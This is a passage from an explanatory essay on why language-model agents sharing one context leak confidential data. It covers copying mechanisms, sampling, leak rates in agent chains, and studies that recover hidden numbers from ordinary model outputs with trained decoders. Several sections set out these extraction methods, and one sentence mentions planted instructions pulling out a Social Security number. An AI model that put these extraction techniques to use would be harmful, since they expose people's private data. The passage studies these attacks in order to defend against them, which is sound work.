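The experiments fit the milder reading. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained chains of two to five small language models on medical exam questions. With LLaMA-7B, the average mutual information between an agent's output and its own secret rose steadily, from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five, slowing slightly at the end. An adversary failed to infer the secrets in 42% of cases with two agents but in only 21% with five. Leakage rose even though the fourth agent's job was to rewrite text so that it leaked less, and the fifth's was to check for compliance.

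These figures don't directly test the theorem, because they are averages of what each agent revealed about its own secret, while the theorem concerns everything that the final output reveals. The secrets in this experiment were technical items, such as numerical representations of private prompts, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

A shared context is also worse than the situation in the paper, whose theory assumes that no agent reads an earlier agent's secret directly and that each output reveals only a little. If a personnel agent adds the whole file to an append-only context, it reveals everything at the first step. In a chain of short messages, each agent can at least drop what the next one doesn't need.

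### Data that was already inside one organisation

The company might reply that the data has stayed inside the company, which already held the engineer's file, the legal memo and the price limits. On this view, all four agents work for the company and a language model is office software, so no outsider learns anything when the finance agent reads a diagnosis.

Exposure is different from a leak, but sensitive data can reach the wrong people even within one organisation. Bhattarai and Vu imagine a research group whose agent learns the methods that one member prefers for crystallography experiments and stores them in a "playbook" for the whole group. When another member later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished project. Everyone involved belongs to the same small team, and the agent has worked as designed, by remembering whatever improves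 its work. In a scenario from Patil and colleagues, also set inside one organisation, a questioner combines records of flights, payments, staff details and approvals to find out that Jane Smith in marketing flew to Honolulu on a company voucher, and which manager approved it.

Before pooling, someone who wanted an engineer's diagnosis, a settlement sum and a rival's price had to ask three departments, and each could have refused or at least wondered why. A shared context removes the departments' chance to refuse, even though nobody decided to remove it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same effect on screens that show several agents' work side by side, where anyone with access can see customer records, financial projections and employee information together.

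The company never had the right to pool some of the data, such as the diagnosis and the rival's quotation. One of the four agents also writes to an outside firm, so data held inside the organisation could leave it in a single letter.

The objection holds for some users. A self-employed accountant who runs four agents on her own books is allowed to read everything in the shared context, so only text that goes to other people needs care. In a small firm, one manager may already handle staff, contracts, payments and suppliers, and will know all twenty values while writing to the supplier. Firms have always accepted this, but they choose such managers carefully and have few of them. A shared context gives every agent the same access, including one that needs only four facts to write its letter.

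## How a model reproduces data from its context

When the supplier agent starts its letter, its context window holds 12,000 tokens, perhaps three of which give the engineer's diagnosis. The diagnosis leaks only if the model writes those tokens, or others that reveal it, into the letter. The model can do this without any decision to disclose the diagnosis, because it produces every token by the same calculation, whether the token is part of an order number or part of the words "heart attack".

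### From the context to the next token

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that relate the tokens of a text to one another by a calculation known as attention. A transformer contains many attention heads. At each step, as *DySCO* (2026) describes it, every head spreads its attention over all the tokens so far. The head represents the current position by a list of numbers q, and each token i by a list kᵢ. Its weight on token i is

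aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √D) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √D)

where q·kᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, D is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The weights add up to one, and the head passes on information from each token in proportion to its weight. An exponential is never zero, so the diagnosis has some influence, usually a minute one, on every token of the letter. Some models limit part of their layers to recent tokens in order to save memory, but many of these keep other layers that read everything.

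After the last layer, the network has a single list of numbers, h, that represents the text so far. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, write the probability that the next token is v as

p(v) = exp(w_v·h) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ·h)

where w_v is a list that the model stores for token v, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

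Suppose the letter so far reads "We must postpone the delivery because of our engineer's". The model might give "absence" a probability of 0.7, "illness" 0.2 and "heart" 0.02, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. One letter in fifty would continue with "heart", and "attack" would very probably follow.

### Copying

Without the personnel file in its window, the model would hardly ever continue that sentence with "heart". The file makes the word more likely because models learn from text that repeats itself. According to Godey and Artzi, about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages for training models, have appeared earlier in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens. A model that predicts such text well has to be good at copying. The letter also depends on copying, since the model can get the order number only from the supplier's file.

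Researchers first traced copying to attention heads they named induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. For example, if the shared context contains the line "Password: plum47heron" and an agent later writes "Password:", an induction head makes "plum" more likely. Each copied token then provides the match for the next, so "47" and then "heron" become more likely.

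The mechanism needs two layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. In the first layer, a head at the position of "plum" attends to the previous token and records at that position that "Password:" came just before. In the second, a head at the new "Password:" attends mostly to the position with that record and retrieves "plum". One layer is not enough because "plum" and the new "Password:" initially have no information in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same principle.

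Induction heads depend on matching text, and a letter about machine parts may share no phrases with a personnel file. Retrieval heads can copy without such a match. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes induction heads as responding to local repetition and retrieval heads as fetching a passage from far back because its meaning answers a query.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, discovered retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in long, unrelated texts of up to 50,000 tokens and asking the model about it. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers recorded how often each attention head gave its largest weight to the token in the hidden sentence that the model was writing. Only 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth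 of the sentence. When the researchers disabled the 50 strongest heads, about 5% of the total, every model's success rate fell below 50%, whereas disabling random heads did much less damage. One model without its retrieval heads still answered fluently but recommended going to the beach instead.

Nobody asks the supplier agent for a diagnosis the way somebody asked for the hidden sentence in these tests. But an instruction to explain a delay is much like a question about why it happened, and the diagnosis is the most specific answer in the agent's context window.

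Disabling the heads that copy would be a poor remedy, because the model also uses them to copy the order number and address into the letter. Wu and colleagues also found that disabling them impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which a model keeps returning to earlier text. An agent that reasons in writing is therefore likely to copy details into its notes as it works, before it writes anything for an outsider.

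Suppressing word-for-word copying would not be enough to prevent leakage. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second group of attention heads that copy whole words and their meanings, in parallel with the heads that copy individual tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Paraphrasing makes a password useless, but it can still leak a medical condition, since "a serious cardiac event" reveals nearly as much as "a heart attack".

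Developers are trying to make models copy better. Godey and Artzi added a component that predicts the next token by pointing to a place in the context. They hid a seven-digit number in texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small model whose layers could each read only 256 tokens back found the number in 14.3% of tests without the component and 99.4% with it. A model that could already read the whole text improved much less, from 49.7% to 54.8%. The component is useful for finding order numbers, but it would work equally well on bank account numbers.

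### No step checks who will read the text

None of these calculations uses a list of who may receive what. The context contains the supplier's name, but only as a few more tokens that influence the probabilities along with the other 12,000. A well-trained model often keeps a diagnosis out of a business letter because training has made such words improbable there, not because any part of the software has classified the diagnosis as off limits. The basic effect of having data in the context window is easy to measure.

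*HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for the memory systems of agents, compares the same 729 tasks with and without stored facts. Each task allows some facts in the reply and rules out others.

| | No memory | All facts in the context window |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed facts that appeared in the reply | 26.5% | 96.5% |
| Disallowed facts that appeared in the reply | 1.2% | 50.8% |
| Replies that were helpful and leaked nothing | 33.2% | 29.1% |

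The clear gap between the first two rows in the right-hand column shows that the model distinguished between the two kinds of fact. But it disclosed about half of what it should have withheld, and the extra information did not increase the number of replies that were both helpful and clean. Three systems that fetched the facts from an outside store when needed did about as badly, disclosing 45.5% to 53.3% of the disallowed facts. These results are for one agent with one user's data, so they do not measure how much worse leakage would be from a context containing data from four departments.

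### The probability of a whole value

A model reproduces a value in full only if it writes each of its tokens in turn, so the probabilities multiply:

P(v₁ … vₙ) = p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × … × p(vₙ | v₁ … vₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that the model has already written". If each of eight tokens has a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The credentials that Tapwal and colleagues used in their tests were eight to twelve tokens long.

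| Probability of each token | Value of 8 tokens | Value of 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 89% |

The high-probability rows are the realistic ones once copying has begun, because each token then helps predict the next. Tapwal and colleagues found that entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, drops while a model writes out a credential. Their detector, PRISM, uses this drop as one of its signals. The first token is usually the uncertain one. If a model writing a letter starts a particular value 0.15% of the time and then completes it with probability 0.66, about 0.1% of letters leak that value.

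Even a small chance of a leak per letter adds up when a company sends many letters. The chance of at least one leak in n independent letters, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% after 100 letters and 63% after 1,000. A short test can therefore easily miss the problem. A developer who reads 100 letters has about a 90% chance of seeing no leak, and would have to read roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

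Whether replies are independent depends on what stays the same between them. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, trained a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on code that contained invented private values, then gave it the first three quarters of each value and had it try to complete the rest. The data was in the model's weights rather than its context, but the software drew tokens in the same way. The model approximately recovered 24.7% of the values with one attempt at each, 49.3% with eight attempts, and 66.3% with 128. If every value had had the same 24.7% chance on every attempt, eight attempts would have recovered 90% of them, and 128 practically all.

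The formula's estimate is too high because some values leaked much more easily than others. In 128 attempts, the model revealed 94.7% of the file paths but only 9.3% of the usernames. Further attempts mostly revealed the same easily leaked values again. Similarly, an average leak rate of 0.1% might come from one kind of letter that nearly always leaks and hundreds of kinds that never do. A company that sends a random mixture of 1,000 letters would still have a 63% chance of at least one leak. A company that sends one kind of letter 1,000 times would probably have no leaks, but it could have nearly 1,000 if it sends the kind that leaks.

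*It Takes Two* (2026) provides some evidence that leaks of data from the context add up over repeated tasks. It uses CIMemories, a benchmark in which facts about a user accumulate over a series of tasks, and a fact that is appropriate to disclose in one task may be inappropriate in the next. The share of facts that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had wrongly disclosed at least once rose to about 26% after 48 tasks. The memory also grew during the test, so repetition alone does not explain the rise.

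### Why temperature zero does not prevent leaks

Developers can make a model's choices less random by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. Tyagi and colleagues give the standard formula. The software replaces each probability p(v) with

p(v)^(1/T) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one. If "illness" has a probability of 0.6 and "heart" 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token approaches certainty and all the others approach zero. Software therefore treats a temperature of zero as an instruction always to take the most probable token.

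Setting the temperature to zero prevents a leak that begins with an unlikely token, but it guarantees any leak in which every token is the most likely choice. The eight-token value with a 66% chance now appears every time, and so can a value that looked safe. If each of that value's eight tokens has a probability of 0.4 and every alternative is less likely, the model writes the whole value in 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, of replies at a temperature of one and in all replies at zero.

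*Leak@k* (2025) shows both effects, again with data in the weights. The paper tested models after "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove particular information. At temperature zero, 19% of 400 questions still drew out the information. With random sampling, the other 81% also did, in about 11% of replies. Yet the average leak rate over all questions hardly changed, so some of the questions that had always drawn out the information now did so only part of the time.

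In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies, because computers round the results of long sums and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studies a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. In its core tests, 9.34% of outputs failed to match exactly, which the paper attributes to this rounding. When "illness" and "heart" are nearly tied, the model could therefore choose different words on different days. Even from a perfectly repeatable letter, a developer can learn little about next week's letter, which will have a different order number and a slightly different context.

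### Chains of agents

In a shared context, several agents read the same value, and each of them might reproduce it. Tapwal and colleagues call the result "propagation amplification". If agent i retrieves a secret in a chain of K agents, and each later agent j has probability pⱼ of reproducing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − pᵢ₊₁)(1 − pᵢ₊₂) … (1 − p_K)

In the company with four agents, three others run after the personnel agent. If each has a 10% chance of repeating the diagnosis, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The formula leaves out the agent that retrieved the secret, so it gives a probability of zero for the rival's price, which the supplier agent retrieves at the end of the chain. However, the supplier agent is the only one that writes to an outsider.

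Multiplying the terms assumes that the agents' chances are independent. Tapwal and colleagues call this assumption conservative for an append-only context, because an agent that repeats a secret adds another copy to the context, which can make the next agent more likely to repeat it too. In their view, this positive dependence strengthens the case that risk grows along the chain.

Positive dependence between agents lowers the chance that at least one of them repeats a secret. If two agents each have a 10% chance of repeating it and are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If they always repeat it together or not at all, the chance is 10%, because the second agent never leaks the secret when the first doesn't. With three such agents, the chance is still 10% if they always leak together, but about 27% if they are independent.

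| How the three agents' repetitions are related | Chance that at least one repeats the secret |
|---|---|
| All three or none | 10% |
| Independent | 27% |
| Never more than one | 30% |

The assumption is conservative because it tends to overstate the risk when agents make mistakes together, but the paper's argument seems to need the opposite. Agents probably make mistakes together to some extent, since they read the same text and may run on the same model.

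The formula avoids this problem if pⱼ is instead the chance that agent j repeats the secret when no agent between it and the source has done so. The product is then exact without assuming independence, but extra copies of the secret don't affect it. For example, suppose two agents each have a 10% chance of repeating the secret, and the second agent's chance rises to 50% if the first has repeated it. The chance of at least one repetition is still 19%, because the 50% applies only after the first agent has repeated the secret.

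The extra copies raise the last agent's overall chance of repeating the secret from 10% to 14% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%). This is arguably the more important figure, and it is the one that Tapwal and colleagues measure, since they define a leak as a secret in the final output. Their formula, however, counts a repetition by any later agent. If the finance agent repeats the diagnosis in its notes and the supplier agent leaves it out, the event counts under the formula but not under the definition. Lengthening a chain can never lower the chance that at least one agent repeats a secret, but it can lower the chance that the last one does, for instance if a company adds a final agent whose only job is to fill in a standard letter.

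How much leaks also depends on how the agents are connected. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document with invented personal details and let the agents exchange messages for up to ten rounds. Another agent had instructions to gather information, which made this a mild form of attack. The agents had no shared window and could read only their neighbours' replies. In a chain of six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, the gatherer recovered 21.8% of the details when it was next to the agent with the document, 13.5% at two steps away, 6.4% at three, 3.5% at four and 1.3% at five. Each relay lost roughly half of what it received, whereas an append-only context has no relays.

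Liu and colleagues also found that nearly all the leakage occurred in the first three or four rounds. Under the independence formula, every further round would have added to the total. The most likely explanation, as in the experiment with private values in code, is that some details leak easily and others hardly at all.

### The undefended PRISM test

Tapwal and colleagues measured leakage in a sequence of four agents running on small open models. A planner on Llama 3.1 8B passed its work to a researcher on Gemma 2 9B, followed by a coder on Qwen 2.5 7B and an executor on Mistral 7B, which wrote the final output. The agents shared an append-only context and could search a simulated company's files, which contained 40 secrets such as passwords and keys. Without any defence, the final output contained at least one secret in 71.2% of 2,000 synthetic tasks. The average was 11.52 secrets per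 task, counting repetitions. Each task targeted at most three secrets, so the agents must have repeated secrets often, written out secrets unrelated to the task, or both.

All the tasks belonged to attack categories, but they varied across three levels of pressure. Low-pressure tasks were benign queries with very little adversarial intent, and high-pressure tasks were explicit attempts to obtain credentials.

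| Pressure | Tasks | Tasks with a secret in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 70.4% |
| Medium | 660 | 70.1% |
| High | 640 | 73.5% |

Pushing harder for the secrets barely increased the leak rate. Routine tasks leaked more often than attacks, with rates of 80.5% for configuration file reviews and 83.2% for debugging, against 56.4% for planted instructions and 59.4% for role play. The models may have recognised some of the cruder attacks, or the routine tasks may have led them to open more files containing keys. Either way, this is fairly strong evidence that these four models did not need an attacker to reproduce a secret.

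The 71.2% result is weaker evidence about leaks, because the test counted any secret in the final output, regardless of who would read it. An administrator who asks for a review of a configuration file may be entitled to see the password in it, so some of the 71.2% could be reproduction without a leak. The test may also have involved some adversarial intent, since it was described as "minimal" rather than absent.

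In a closer analysis of 26 tasks, the researcher was the first agent to retrieve a secret in 14 tasks and the coder in six. The counts were the same for the first agent to *write* a secret in its output, which suggests that agents usually copied a secret as soon as they found it. The amplification formula omits the agent that made these first copies. Of the 78 messages between agents, 34 contained at least one secret, and 289 copies reached the executor, compared with 169 for the coder.

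Tapwal and colleagues tested amplification directly by varying the length of the chain from one agent to four, and they report that the leak rate rose with every added agent. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the rates for the four lengths. The planner never retrieved a secret in the 26 tasks, so if the chain of one was the planner alone and the chain of two added the researcher, the rate would have risen simply because the researcher opened files. An experiment to isolate amplification would have to place the same secret in the context at the start and then add agents that retrieve nothing.

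Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that chains of agents revealed more on medical questions as they grew from two agents to five. The rise was nearly the same on financial questions, from 0.51 to 1.10 with LLaMA-7B. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to one set of tasks, though neither result shows whether a secret reaches the end of a chain.

### What small models can show about current ones

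The four models in the PRISM test have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so a company would be unlikely to choose them today for work on contracts and personnel files. The test still shows that copying from a shared context can expose secrets on a large scale during nearly ordinary work. Current models generate text in the same way, and Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every long-context model they examined.

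The leakage rate does not carry over from one model to another. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, four agents could all read one another's replies, and the gatherer recovered 29.7% of the personal details when the agents ran on Llama-3.1-70B, 16.5% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 4.7% with GPT-4o. The agents, documents and instructions were the same, so the choice of model changed the rate by a factor of six. Model size does not explain the difference, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 5.3%, close to that of GPT-4o.

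Newer models are probably better both at finding a detail in a long context and at judging whether to mention it. The first improvement makes leakage more likely, while the second reduces it but has not eliminated it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites CIMemories results in which leading 2025 models disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. Gupta and colleagues still recorded inappropriate disclosures by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, working as a single agent.

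The kind of data may matter as much as the age of the model. Passwords and keys have a recognisable form, and developers can train a model to withhold them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B leaked almost no social security or credit card numbers, while dates, times and places leaked most. A current model may well keep a banking password out of a letter to a supplier and still mention the day an engineer went into hospital.

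## Outputs that reveal a secret without stating it

A supplier can sometimes learn about a secret from letters that never mention it. A language model computes the probability of each token from its whole context window, so the supplier agent might have worded its letter slightly differently if the window had contained a different banking password. Someone who collects enough text and knows how the model usually writes may be able to infer something about the password from such differences.

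### Independence as a standard

Noninterference, developed at the research institute SRI in the 1980s, is a strict computer security standard for this problem. A payroll program, for example, meets it with respect to visitors if nothing the program does can affect what visitors later see.

Language models choose their tokens at random, so for them the standard has to apply to probabilities. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, which presents a programming language for agents with computer-checked security proofs, give the usual form: inputs that look the same to an observer must lead to the same probabilities for everything the observer sees. For a secret that could be either s or s′, this means

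P(y | s) = P(y | s′) for every output y

If this holds, the observer learns nothing about the secret, however many outputs he collects.

The letter to the supplier can't meet this standard for the engineer's diagnosis, because a worse illness means a later delivery date. A more sensible requirement is that the letter should depend on the diagnosis only through the common state c, which includes the date:

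P(y | s, c) = P(y | s′, c)

The supplier can then infer whatever the date itself implies, but nothing more.

It is hard to keep a secret from having any influence on the outputs of a model that has read it. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the influence of sensitive tokens, using a graded standard from differential privacy. Apart from a small allowed chance of failure, adding the sensitive text may multiply or divide the probability of any output by at most e^ε. At ε = 0, the text has no influence. At ε = 0.1, it can make an output at most 10.5% more likely. These limits add up over repeated outputs, so with ε = 0.1 for each letter, a set of 20 letters could be up to e², or 7.4, times as likely with the sensitive text as without it.

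A supplier can learn nothing from a tiny shift in the probability of one adjective, so the practical risk depends on how large these shifts are and who could detect them.

### The missing 47

Suppose a developer tells a model to keep the number 47 secret, and a user asks for lists of 20 random numbers between 00 and 99. The model never writes 47 and writes the other 99 numbers equally often. After n numbers, the expected count of other values that have not yet appeared is 99 × (98/99)ⁿ.

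| Lists | Numbers written | Other values still missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 81 |
| 10 | 200 | 13 |
| 25 | 500 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.004 |

One list reveals almost nothing, but after 50 lists, 47 is almost certainly the only number that has never appeared. A filter that searched for "47" would have passed every list. To meet the standard, the model would have to write 47 as often as it would without the secret, about once in every hundred numbers.

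Models don't choose random numbers evenly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models give to each number when a user asks for a random one. Models trained to follow instructions gave multiples of ten no more than 12% of the probability they would have if every number were equally likely. If a model never answers 50, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is hiding 50, and an observer would need to know how often the model normally answers 47 before treating a missing 47 as strong evidence.

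A model can also hint at a secret by avoiding it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them for a short story. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whether the word was "violin" or "copper". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A story without a lighthouse therefore suggests that the word is "lighthouse" but doesn't prove it, since three or four of the stories for other words had no lighthouse either.

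### Recovering digits from ordinary answers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest study of this effect, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They placed a random number in the standing instructions of eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and told each model never to reveal it. They then tried five direct requests with each of four secrets on every model, and none of the 160 attempts extracted the secret.

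The researchers then made 18 types of ordinary request, such as for 20 random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. A decoder, usually a small language model trained for the purpose, predicted the secret from the answers. Training the decoder required no real secrets, because an observer can give the same commercial model invented secrets and record how its answers change.

| Length of secret | Chance of guessing it | Recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 | Recovered from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
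|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Four digits | 0.01% | 82% | 44% |

With eight-digit secrets, the best decoder correctly identified 41% of the individual digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked far less with two-digit secrets, and decoding their outputs was no better than guessing with four-digit secrets.

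These figures are for the combination of prompt, number of answers and decoder that worked best for each model and length, so they probably overstate what an observer would achieve with a combination fixed in advance. This selection does not explain the effect itself, because the same decoders gained at most 0.02 over chance when trained on shuffled secrets.

The 82% figure also depends on follow-up requests, in which the observer asked for new numbers that fitted the digits guessed so far. Without these requests, the best result for Opus was 44%. Somebody who only reads letters that a company has already sent could not use this method.

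Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a four-digit PIN and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it in one digit. They then used the model's weights to calculate which PIN would have made the remaining lists most likely. With about 20 lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities.

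This method needs no trained decoder, but it needs the model's weights, which the makers of commercial models keep private. It also needs varied answers. When asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and accuracy in telling the PINs apart fell to chance.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles the missing 47. They define a model's suppression of a secret as

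1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is the secret number's share of all the numbers of the same length that the model writes. P(uniform) is the share it would have if all those numbers were equally common, which is 1% for two digits. Suppression is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes the secret as often as chance predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so the secret made up about 0.37% of its two-digit numbers. The comparison is fair even though models write some numbers more often than others, because the researchers drew the secrets at random. If a model's answers did not depend on the secret, the secret would make up 1% of its two-digit numbers on average.

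Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly do. Among the three models the paper treats as leaky in this comparison, the correlation was only 0.50, which means the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbouring models. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets more than Opus did, with a score of 0.69, but leaked less.

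A decoder that recovers every two-digit secret is probably using other changes besides suppression, such as which numbers the model writes more often instead. Opus still wrote the secret about a third as often as chance predicts. Even if it had never written the secret, the absence would stand out only among hundreds of numbers, and the researchers collected ten answers per secret for each type of prompt.

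If avoiding a secret reveals it, a more forceful instruction to protect it could make the secret easier to infer. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction but using the same decoder, which they had trained on the default wording. The table shows the share of individual digits in two-digit secrets that the decoder got right, compared with 10% for guessing.

| Model | Long formal policy | Default instruction | One-line instruction |
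|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

The test used only ten secrets, and some of the figures for the one-line instruction could be low because the decoder was matching the wrong pattern. That error cannot explain why Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked more under the formal policy than under the wording used to train the decoder. The wording made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

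Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B, where stronger instructions reduced leakage. They tried to tell from a single list of numbers which of four PINs was present, if any, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They were right in 79.2% of cases with a plain instruction not to reveal the password, 60.0% when the instruction said not to let the password affect the numbers, and 44.0% when it warned of an audit for leaks. The model is different and much smaller, but the wording may matter too. The second instruction comes close to asking for numbers that are independent of the password, whereas the formal policy mostly forbids ways of disclosing the secret. So stronger secrecy instructions increase this kind of leakage in some models, but not in general.

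Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B leaked under every wording the researchers tried on them. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) may explain why. It reports that a concept remains recoverable from a model's internal calculations after the model is told to suppress it. A suppressed concept is harder to recover than one the model may mention freely, but far easier than one absent from the context.

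### Letters, emails and stories

Office agents rarely write lists of random numbers, and there is weaker evidence that ordinary text leaks secrets. Fairoze and colleagues found that responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a recipe or a creative paragraph, revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets.

The answers did depend on the secret in an easier test, which used 178 real user prompts and a one-digit secret. Every digit was deleted from the answers before decoding. A decoder using the text's overall meaning still identified the secret in 61.3% of 80 cases with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, answer length was the most useful clue. One digit is much less information than a bank account number, but deleting the digits rules out copying as the explanation.

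The same researchers also tested whether outputs reveal personal facts, using a user's stored memories from the CIMemories benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of memories, had it write routine texts, and trained a classifier to tell whether a particular memory had been in the context. The classifier's advantage, its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that judged only whether the text repeated or stated the memory.

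In one case, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both methods detected that memory. The context also said the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned this, and only the classifier detected it.

A single correct guess of this kind is weak evidence, because the classifier raised many false alarms. Its detection rate was 63.8%, so an advantage of 0.319 implies that it also reported about 32% of absent memories as present. When the researchers restricted it to the judge's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it found 14.0% of the memories that were present, compared with 8.2% for the judge. The experiment covered 15 memories from one user's profile. It shows that a trained classifier can find more than a search for stated facts would, but not that it can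 reliably reconstruct a user's profile.

How much a text reveals also depends on how much freedom the writer has. In Holtzman and West's main experiment, a language model read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer knew a particular secret word. It was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing, though the word never appeared in the stories. Some clues were obvious, such as a story that described a slender stringed instrument and the bow lying near it when the secret was "violin". Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was, and five-paragraph essays revealed little for all but one model. A letter about a delivery date has a fixed purpose and a conventional form, so it is probably more like the essay than the story.

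### What an observer needs

To recover a number with Fairoze and colleagues' method, an observer must know how many digits it has and which model wrote the text, and must be able to query that model freely. The researchers put the one-time cost of collecting training data from Claude Opus 4.6 at $134 for two-digit secrets and about $5,000 for the four-digit method with follow-up requests. A decoder trained on this data then works against other users of the model, but the observer still needs answers from the agent that holds the secret.

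The number leaks only if the developer has also marked it as secret. When the researchers put several numbers of the same length in one context and protected only one, the decoder did no better than chance on the unprotected numbers. In the simplest arrangement, it recovered the protected two-digit number in 38% of cases with Opus and 54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When that number was one line among other facts and figures in a personal memory file, the rate fell to 3% for Opus and 1% for GPT-5.4, which is about chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaked it in 60% of cases.

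Newer models may not be safer. Holtzman and West detected no leakage from Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, but their test succeeded 84% of the time on a Llama model with 70 billion. Fairoze and colleagues found that an open model leaked more as its instruction training progressed. They also suggest that more capable commercial models leak more, but their evidence is a correlation across eight models that loses statistical significance if either of two particular models is left out.

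The paper also reports that an attacker who can plant instructions may extract an entire US Social Security number from a personal agent.

### When several parties share the context

The risk of this kind of inference seems small when a supplier receives one letter about machine parts, because the letter leaves little room for variation and the supplier has no way to ask for more letters. The main danger is still that the model states a secret outright in the letter.

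A party with continuing access can infer a secret more easily. If the supplier's agent joins the company's group chat, or bargains with its purchasing agent for weeks, it can ask many questions and compare the answers. A price limit is especially exposed because the company would mark it as secret, but the purchasing agent has to use it to bargain. The agent's offers depend on the limit, since they have to stop somewhere below it. Its remarks about packaging or delivery could be independent of the limit, but no instruction tested so far guarantees that.

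Most of the twenty sensitive values in the company's shared context would probably have no individual instruction to keep them secret. Evidence from unprotected numbers suggests that an observer could not recover an unmarked salary from lists of random figures, but nothing would tell the model not to state the salary outright. Marking all twenty values as secret should make the model less likely to state them, but it would also give some models more values to avoid in a recognisable way. For a single letter, marking them all is probably still better, because a reader needs no decoder to learn a salary that the letter states.

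A shared context can also let one person's data influence what a model writes about someone else. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine tended to give completions closer in meaning to koalas than when the first sentence was missing, and in four the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same man. The details were not secrets, and the prompts were very short, so the effect may be weaker in a window of 12,000 tokens. But if it carries over, an agent writing a reference for one employee could describe them less warmly because the shared context contains a written warning to another.

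## Why models lose track of who may know what

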